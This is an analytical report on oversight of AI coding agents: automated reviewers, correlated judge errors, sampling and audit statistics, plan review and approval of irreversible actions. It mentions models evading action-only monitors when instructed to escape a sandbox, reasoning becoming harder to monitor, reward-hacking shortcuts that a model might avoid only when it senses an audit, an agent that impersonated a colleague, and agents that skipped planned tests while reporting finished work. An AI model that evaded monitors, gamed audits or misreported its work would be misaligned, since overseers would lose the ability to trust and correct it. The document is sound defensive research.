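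The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and gives the reviewing model a short report of what happened. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the agent caused harm in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks.

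One of the six was auto mode running on a small OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so the result doesn't measure the product customers use. The method also can't undo an action whose effects leave the container, such as a sent email.

### Shared blind spots

Since automated checks are cheap, an organisation could add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same action only 2.9% of the time. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because models have blind spots in common. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, the share of dangerous actions that both miss is:

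m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same things.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The study did not test reviewers of agent actions, but if their errors were equally correlated, adding a second reviewer would cut misses from 17 in 100 to 11, rather than to the 3 expected if their errors were independent.

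The researchers express the loss as a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much as 3.5 independent judges.

Using a second reviewer from another company hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among all the models was slightly less accurate than a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok.

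Models can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced almost none. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds similar clusters and points out that differences in difficulty could produce them. But when Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models stayed the same on one dataset and fell only slightly on another, so difficulty, at least as they measured it, doesn't explain much of the overlap.

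A human reviewer won't help much with cases that are hard for both people and models. In the tester experiment, people caught 14% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% (six of 116) of those that auto mode missed. Some commands may have looked less dangerous than others to both people and models.

A different model finds some different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, with little added by mixing models.

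Xiang and colleagues' results also suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than its origin. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

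GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13. A weaker reviewer can therefore do damage if its changes take effect automatically. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models tend to criticise correct code and more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

How an organisation sets up the check also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to their own work. The models were more lenient in the follow-up, and in one setting were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference on its own. A separate reviewer that never reads the agent's side of the conversation, like auto mode's classifier, should avoid much of this bias.

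### AI review of pull requests

AI reviewers also read finished code and can comment on a whole change at once. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers. The time to a review decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that moved quickly to AI agents. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers saw no significant change.

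Quality didn't improve along with speed. At least one of six warning signs, such as a very large change or a missing description, appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, compared with 78% to 94% when AI took part in the review.

That gap comes mainly from one warning sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that reads every change will trigger it however good its comments are. The study therefore doesn't show that AI review lets more bugs through, but it also provides no evidence that AI review is better.

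It does show people relying on the AI's reading of a change. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually summarised the change and a person answered with one short comment. One project merged a change after the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." Counting that as a human review would overstate how much the person had checked.

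### Agents that are harder to monitor

To keep misses level as volume grows, reviewers have to improve faster than agents become harder to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than it expected.

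One of these properties is readable reasoning, since many monitors read the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

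Auto mode doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so this trend wouldn't weaken it directly. But according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models more often got past a monitor that sees only actions when researchers told them to break out of a weak simulated sandbox. The models were following instructions, so the tests measure their ability to do this but not how often they would try it in ordinary work.

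### Why people still have to check the reviewer

Like a human team's records, an automated reviewer's log doesn't show what the reviewer missed. In the example with a million actions a day, the reviewer blocks 4,083 actions if it misses 17% of the dangerous ones. If it missed 30%, it would block 4,070. The daily total would vary by more than 13 by chance, so a manager watching the log wouldn't notice that the number of missed dangerous actions had nearly doubled. To measure the miss rate, someone has to examine actions that the reviewer allowed, or plant dangerous ones and see whether it blocks them.

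A second model could do some of this work, but it would tend to miss the same things as the first. It would also often have to guess whether the user had consented to an action, and such guesses were the main source of auto mode's misses. For example, the person who wrote "clean up the PR" would have to say whether that included overwriting the project's history.

Automated reviewers need testing after launch as well as before, because the agent, the reviewer and the work all change. The March figures describe a classifier that Anthropic has since altered several times, and newer models have replaced the agents it checked. Tests on a fixed set of examples can also mislead. Khullar and colleagues found that a model asked to check its own work looked more reliable on prepared examples than on actions it had just taken.

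People can estimate an error rate by checking a sample of actions, and the sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the total. They then need to act on what they find, by changing the reviewer's rules or taking some decisions back. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

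## Reviewing a sample of actions

When agents take more actions than people can read, reviewers can still estimate the failure rate by checking a random sample. The precision of the estimate depends on how many actions they check and very little on how many the agents took, so the same team can keep measuring the rate as inference gets cheaper and volume grows. But checking a small sample prevents almost none of the failures, because nearly all of them are in actions that nobody reviews.

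### What 3,000 checks can show

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's actions are failures and a reviewer checks n actions at random. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n. After a clean sample, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

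p ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends what statisticians call the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

If 3,000 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 0.1%. At 30 seconds each and $60 an hour, the checks take 25 hours and cost $1,500. The total number of actions isn't in the formula. It matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the total, and even then only a little. For an agent that took 100,000 actions, the limit falls from 0.100% to 0.098%.

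If the reviewer does find failures, the limit rises:

| Failures found in 3,000 checks | Best estimate of the failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If they recognise only a fraction d, the limit after a clean sample is about 3 / (n × d). At 80% detection, 3,000 clean checks give a limit of 0.125%. At 14%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, the limit is 0.7%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take more than 21,000 clean checks.

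In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) also allowed for missed faults when they looked for faulty tests in records of agents' work. They assumed that people notice 80% of faults and a model 50%. To rule out a fault rate of 5%, they therefore needed about 75 records with no faults found if people did the grading, and about 120 if a model did.

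Failures also tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause failures throughout a session. Checking every action in 27 sessions of 111 actions, about 3,000 in total, is therefore much less informative than checking one action from each of 3,000 sessions. The earlier formula for the effective number of independent judges also applies to actions. If the correlation between actions in the same session is 0.1, the 27 sessions are equivalent to about 250 independent checks, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1.2%.

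*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated testing eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. An analysis that wrongly treated the tasks as independent found a false difference between the systems 19% of the time, compared with 3.5% for one that accounted for tasks from the same project being related.

When a sample covers many sessions, a reviewer often has to read what came before each action to judge it, so a check may take much longer than 30 seconds. Some harms appear only across several steps, as when an agent sends an approved recipient a file that the user wanted kept private. To catch those, a reviewer would have to sample whole sessions and accept a less precise estimate.

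### Failures that sampling lets through

A failure rate of 0.1% means 100 failures in 100,000 actions and 100,000 failures in 100 million. The table shows how many failures there could still be in total if reviewers find none in a sample of 3,000 actions, and how large a sample with no failures would have to be to rule out a total of more than about 100.

| Actions taken | Failures still plausible after 3,000 clean checks | Clean checks needed to rule out more than 100 failures |
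|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 | About 3,000 |
| 1 million | About 1,000 | About 30,000 |
| 100 million | About 100,000 | About 3 million |

The last column grows in proportion to the number of actions. Sampling therefore keeps up with volume only if the company's goal is to limit the failure rate. If it can tolerate only a fixed number of failures, it has to keep checking about 3% of its agents' actions.

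Reviewing a random sample of actions would stop few failures. If 100,000 of 100 million actions (0.1%) are failures, a reviewer who checks 3,000 actions at random will find about three of them, usually after the damage is done.

Sampling works better against faults that recur. If reviewers check a fraction f of actions and a fault occurs k times, the chance that they see it at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

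| Times the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it when reviewers check 0.1% of actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

On average, the fault occurs 1,000 times before it appears in a reviewed action. That may be acceptable for an agent that leaves temporary files behind, but not for one that sends customers' data to the wrong address.

A small random sample is likely to catch a very common fault, but rarer faults take more checks to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI's help. If a quarter of the approved work is not understood by the staff who approved it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If the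 share is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

### Checking risky actions more often

Random checks waste most of a reviewer's time when failures are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them bad, and an automated reviewer flags 10,000 actions, including 80 of the bad ones. The table compares three ways to allocate 3,000 checks.

| How reviewers spend 3,000 checks | Bad actions found, on average | Upper limit on bad unflagged actions if reviewers find none |
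|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.3 | About 1,000 |
| 1,500 flagged, 1,500 unflagged | 12 | About 2,000 |
| All flagged | 24 | None |

Moving half the checks to flagged actions finds 40 times as many bad ones, but gives a less precise upper limit on how many the automated reviewer missed. Checking only flagged actions doubles the number found, but reviewers then learn nothing about the 990,000 unflagged actions.

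The mixed sample contains far too many flagged actions to be representative. Reviewers found bad actions in 12 of 3,000 checks, or 0.4%, when the true rate is 0.01%. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general method for samples like this, in which some items are more likely to be selected than others. Each bad action in the sample counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

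estimated total = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the bad actions found

A flagged action had a 15% chance of selection (1,500 of 10,000), so each bad one that reviewers find counts as 6.7. An unflagged action had a 0.15% chance (1,500 of 990,000), so each bad one they find counts as 660. Reviewers find 12 bad flagged actions, which contribute 80 to the estimate, and an average of 0.03 bad unflagged actions, which contribute 20, giving the correct total of 100.

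That estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples, but a single sample can be far off. In about 97% of samples, reviewers find no bad unflagged actions and the estimate is around 80. In most of the rest, they find one and the estimate is about 740. The standard deviation is about 117, nearly all of it from the unflagged actions, compared with 183 for 3,000 purely random checks.

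Random checks of unflagged actions can reveal faults that the automated reviewer misses, though a manager under pressure might cut them because they look unproductive. Suppose a software update introduces a fault that occurs 500 times in every million actions and that the automated reviewer never flags. Reviewers who check only flagged actions will never see it. If they also check 1,500 random unflagged actions a day, they have a 53% chance of seeing it on the first day and a more than 99% chance of seeing it within a week.

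*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a cheap filter that flags actions for a more thorough model to audit. Auditing only the flagged actions cut the number of audits by about 71%, but the share of unsafe runs detected fell from 81.5% to 72.8%. False alarms also fell, from 11.8% to 5.9% of safe runs, so the filter could be worthwhile where most runs are harmless.

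Pinterest has used risk-weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. According to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, each item's chance of selection rises with this weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how much views and risk matter, and the small number ε lets even items with a very low risk score enter the sample. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11.4 times as many violations per item checked as sampling by views alone. If the risk scores become less accurate, the reweighted estimate stays centred on the true value but becomes less precise.

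An item's views measure how much harm it can do. An organisation that runs agents could instead use the number of customer records an action can reach, or the amount of money it can move. An action that can change a million records would then be far more likely to be sampled than one that can change a single record.

### Letting a model label the sample

Pinterest has a model label the sampled items, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%, and people then recheck a random subset. A model could similarly label a very large sample of an agent's actions. But when failures are rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real failures.

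Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose 0.1% of actions are failures, and the model detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions. It will flag about 0.48% of all actions, nearly five times the true failure rate. The correction recovers the true rate only if the company knows the false positive rate precisely. If it believes that rate is 0.3% instead of 0.4%, the corrected estimate is 0.23%, more than twice the true failure rate.

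The correction can also fail because a model's error rates depend on what it is judging. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three models that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The models recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A correction based on average error rates would therefore still make an agent that takes longer routes look worse than it is.

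In a simulation with four agents, correcting each agent's score with a single pair of error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. A better method has a model label every run and people label a random subset. The overall estimate is then corrected by the average difference between the human and model labels, weighted to account for each run's chance of selection. This reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 percentage points. A model that judges poorly makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the correction depends only on random selection and accurate human labels.

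Reviewers can make their estimates more precise by checking more of the runs where the model's confidence is lowest, as long as every run has some minimum chance of being selected. In one simulation, though, checking all runs at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation did.

### Factories, accounts and content moderation

The practice of inspecting a sample instead of every item is about a century old. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out rules for sampling telephone parts in the Bell System, then the main American telephone company. They published a method in 1929 and a set of tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). Under their method, an inspector takes a random sample from each lot, a batch of pieces made under the same conditions. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains no more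 than a set number of defects, and otherwise checks every remaining piece.

For a lot of 1,000 pieces, one plan limits the chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects to 10%. There are several ways to achieve this:

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Good lots that fail the sample | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 29% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | Under 0.1% | 325 |

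Here a "good" lot comes from a process with 0.45% defects. The plan with the smallest sample is the most expensive in the long run because it allows no defects in the sample, so it sends many good lots to full inspection.

Sampling was acceptable here because not every piece had to be perfect. A defective part might cause some extra work at the next stage, or a later test might catch it. Bad lots were expensive because they had to be fully inspected, so the factory also had a reason to fix its process. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not suit characteristics vital to how a product works if full inspection is feasible. The method spread quickly during the Second World War, when the military had to check huge quantities of equipment, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982).

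Financial auditors' problem is closer to that of agent reviewers, because a company's transactions vary far more than telephone parts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US public companies, and its *AS 2315* says an auditor needs a "reasonable basis for an opinion", which allows some uncertainty. Auditors may sample when the time and cost of examining everything outweigh the likely consequences of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, they must examine everything.

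Auditors usually examine individually any item large enough that an error in it could matter by itself, and sample from the rest. When testing whether staff follow a rule, such as getting approval for payments, an auditor who finds no violations in 60 sampled items may conclude that the violation rate is probably below 5%, which matches the rule of three. Two violations would usually be too many. The PCAOB tells auditors that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect on sample size" unless the population is very small.

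An audit sample supports an opinion about the accounts as a whole. In content moderation, too, the sample measures the system that catches violations. Facebook (2019) compared its samples to those from air-quality stations. Facebook's samples included violations that its systems had found too late, left waiting for review, judged wrongly or never detected. An enforcement log contains far fewer of these violations, just as an automated reviewer's log of blocked actions omits the actions it should have blocked but missed.

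Facebook could have chosen a method that made its numbers look good, so it gave a group of outside experts confidential details of how it sampled and labelled content (Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, 2019). A company that publishes its agents' failure rates would have the same conflict of interest.

### Random audits as a deterrent

Tax agencies audit only a small share of returns but hope to influence all of them. The economist Gary Becker explained the logic in an essay from 1968, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. People break a rule, including a tax rule, if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. In the simplest version, a random audit deters someone when:

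audit chance × chance that the audit detects the violation × penalty > gain

Suppose a taxpayer can save $1,000 by hiding income, and auditors always find hidden income when they look. If the chance of an audit is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 for hiding income to lose money on average. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $100,000. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of being caught has more effect than raising the punishment. If they are right, very rare audits with enormous penalties would deter less than this calculation implies.

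In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied a related problem, in which a lender can learn a borrower's true profits only by paying to verify them. In the simplest form of the best contract, the lender verifies only when the borrower reports too little profit to repay in full, because that is the only report worth faking. For a contractor who uses agents, the report worth faking is that the work went well. That is also the most common report, so a client usually has to choose at random which of these reports to verify.

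Deterrence should work fairly well on companies that deploy agents. Suppose a company has promised a regulator that a person will check 10,000 risky actions, at 50 cents each. Skipping all the checks saves $5,000. If the records show whether each check took place, a regulator who examines 30 actions at random is certain to notice, so a fine just above $5,000 is enough to deter this. If the company skips only 1% of the checks, it saves $50 and has a 26% chance of getting caught, so a fine above about $190 makes that unprofitable too.

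It is hard to prove that a check was real, because people can approve requests without reading them. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors question people soon after selecting their work, before they have time to study it. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it. The people questioned face no disciplinary action, so the pressure comes from the delay. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, but nobody has yet tested whether the audits have that effect.

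Fines are a weaker deterrent for a small company whose agent could cause a very large loss, because the company can't pay more than it owns. They also don't prevent honest mistakes.

For AI models, the argument applies mainly during training. If a shortcut earns one extra point of reward, and auditors examine 5% of training runs and detect the shortcut 80% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 25 points for the shortcut to lower the average reward. But the shortcut would still go unpenalized in 96% of runs, so training might discourage it slowly or unreliably. A model could also learn to avoid the shortcut only when there are signs of an audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for managing long-running agents with budgets and bonuses, assigns audits at random because predictable ones are "equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent".

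Penalizing a model after training has no effect unless the developer retrains it or the model responds to information about audits in its instructions. If reviewers select actions from the logs afterwards, an agent at least can't know when it acts whether anyone will check. But many harmful actions come from misread instructions, as in the earlier "clean up the PR" example, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions has no reason to act differently because it might be audited.

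### Conditions for relying on a sample

A company can estimate how much damage a fault could do before a sample reveals it. If reviewers check 0.1% of actions and a fault costs $2 each time, the average loss before they first see it is about $2,000. At $10,000 each time, the average is $10 million. Sampling is reasonable when a fault costs little each time or someone can undo the damage. Irreversible actions with serious consequences need review before they happen.

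The logs also have to be complete. Under the audit standard, an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from another source, such as shipping documents. An agent's log may show the one command it ran, "python3 setup.py", but not the 50 emails sent by the program that command started. Reviewers could look for such gaps by sampling the mail server's records and tracing each email back to the agent's log. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

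Someone outside the team under review should control the selection, preferably with software that records each action's probability of being selected. Reviewers need those probabilities to reweight the results correctly. Every action needs some chance of selection, including those taken on nights and weekends, when fewer people are watching.

The company also has to measure how well its reviewers detect failures, which is harder than estimating the failure rate. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate of a detection rate requires about 100 confirmed faults. If 10% of records contain a fault, reviewers have to screen about 1,000 records. If only 100 actions in a million are failures, they would have to screen all million. Planting known failures takes much less work, and Reid and colleagues suggest also replaying near misses, which may look more realistic than planted failures.

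Detection rates can change even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), the estimated prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose because the company had trained its labellers better, not because there was more of it. An organisation could see a similar rise after training its reviewers or changing the model that assists them. Rechecking an old sample with the retrained reviewers or the new model would show how much of the rise came from the change in review.

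Finally, the company needs a rule for how many failures in the sample should make it stop its agents. Suppose it accepts a failure rate of up to 0.1%. If it checks 3,000 actions and allows no failures, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.02% would fail the test 45% of the time. Checking 6,300 actions and allowing two failures protects equally well against agents at the 0.1% limit, but the agent with the 0.02% rate would fail only 13% of the time.

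Reviewers who look at the results as they come in need a different calculation. An ordinary 95% interval is meant for a single look at a sample of fixed size. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each, recalculating the interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A manager who stops checking as soon as the interval looks good will often approve an agent that should have failed. Statisticians have developed wider intervals that stay valid however often people look, and in the same simulation these contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the audits. These intervals are valid only while the agent and its mix of tasks stay the same, so reviewers have to start a new count when the company updates the model.

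When a batch failed inspection, Dodge and Romig's inspectors checked every remaining piece. Few companies could do the same for a million agent actions, because checking each for 30 seconds would take more than 8,000 hours. A company could instead pause the agent, require approval for the type of action that went wrong, or have an automated reviewer search the logs for the fault that people found in the sample.

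## Reviewing plans and irreversible actions only

Reviewing a random sample of actions shows how often agents fail but prevents few of the failures. To prevent more failures in the same hours, reviewers can check a plan, a batch of similar actions or a finished result, so that one decision covers many actions. They can also require prior approval only for irreversible actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms are moving towards both practices. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) planned work with their agents and reviewed the results afterwards, but did little live monitoring.

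### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If each action had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, and one objection were enough to reject a plan, users would reject about 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97^16) without paying any more attention.

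Many objections are also matters of taste. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with the researchers' own planning tool, Waypoint. Of the 54 separate requests they made in ordinary plan mode, 12 were about how the plan was presented, 7 corrected or added a requirement, and 6 asked for tests or evidence. Most of the rest asked for clarification, steered the session or concerned implementation choices.

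The format of the plan affects what people notice. Waypoint lists the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual passages. Developers using it made 20 requests for tests or evidence and 15 about required behaviour, but only 7 about presentation. Reviewing and revising a plan took them 18 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 in ordinary plan mode.

People don't always read plans carefully. Of 10 practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed beforehand, six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. The 39% rejection rate shows that people are willing to turn down a plan, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one. Researchers could test whether people spot such steps by planting them in plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

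Even so, reviewing plans saves a lot of time. Checking each action in a 111-action session for 30 seconds takes 55.5 minutes, 6.8 times as long as the average plan review in ordinary plan mode. The saving grows if agents take more actions per plan, although longer plans take longer to read.

### Whether agents follow the plan

Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. In ordinary plan mode, the agents met 11 of the 18 checkable requirements that developers had added. With Waypoint, they met 31 of 33. Most failures in ordinary plan mode involved tests or final checks that the agent had planned but never ran. One agent stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes, yet its code passed every acceptance test.

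Many errors start early enough for a plan review to catch them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model trace the origins of errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error began 18% of the way through a run. In 24 runs, the error arose while the agent was choosing a plan or next step, and in 13 it was already present in the task setup. But in 34 runs, it began during execution, after a plan review would normally have finished.

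Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer could have approved a sensible plan to "ask Alex Turner" with no sign that the agent would do this.

### Confident reviewers of finished work

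Checking the finished result can catch such departures from the plan, if the reviewer knows what to look for. But people miss a lot even in software, which Reid and colleagues note is unusually easy to verify. Legal work, they add, needs a qualified practitioner's assessment.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

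Few participants relied on the automatic checks alone:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one further check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Many of the further checks, such as running the supplied example again, were too general. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

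The 39% figure is specific to these defects, since the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, and a developer with more at stake might check more carefully. But the agent's code was faulty in two out of three tasks, counting visible failures, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do.

A team can also review only the results that an agent is unsure about. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to a person. The reliability of the combined process is:

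reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × accuracy after review

The researchers didn't test human reviewers but assumed that they would get 90% of cases right. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share reviewed to meet a 76% reliability target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
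| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 81% | 68% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At an 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. This rise in review was steeper because the researchers added a five-point safety margin when they chose each threshold, so an 85% target required 90% reliability, equal to the reviewers' assumed accuracy.

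The assumption about reviewers matters a great deal. The study's figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in roughly 46% of the cases it sent for review. If reviewers left those alone and corrected the others at the 39% rate seen among participants in the coding study, about 67% of the reviewed cases would end up right, just below the 68% needed.

### Approval only for irreversible actions

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its public API, checking only those cuts the number of checks 125-fold. With fixed review capacity, the time until the workload returns to its original level is:

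years = ln(reduction in workload) / ln(yearly growth factor)

That gives 4.4 years if the number of actions triples each year and 2.1 years if it grows tenfold. At 1,800 checks a day, the earlier team of ten could check every irreversible action among 225,000 daily actions.

The saving shrinks if irreversible actions need longer checks or if the approval rule is broader. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Its default rule requires approval for the top three classes, which cover actions that are irreversible, are hard to recover from, or can only be compensated for. In 1,209 recorded benchmark runs without attacks, this rule would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or 22%.

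| What people review | Reduction in workload | Years gained if actions triple yearly | Years gained if they grow tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.8% that are irreversible | 125 times | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| The same 0.8%, with checks ten times as long | 12.5 times | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| One plan per 111-action session | 6.8 times | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| The 22% covered by Waghmare and Sufi's rule | 4.6 times | 1.4 | 0.7 |

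If 0.8% of actions need approval, a 111-action session would produce about one prompt, so fatigue within a session should hardly matter. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers would therefore need to use some of the time they save to examine each request more closely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open question for agents that ask only about consequential actions.

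### Making actions reversible

An organisation can reduce the number of approvals further by making more actions reversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

Version control meets the first condition by keeping earlier versions of files. But undoing an agent's change can destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased every edit a colleague had made since. A tool that merged the versions kept the colleague's edits to other paragraphs, but a person had to decide what to keep when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. In the version control system Git, a routine undo command removed a colleague's newer change from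 the branch and left the agent's in place.

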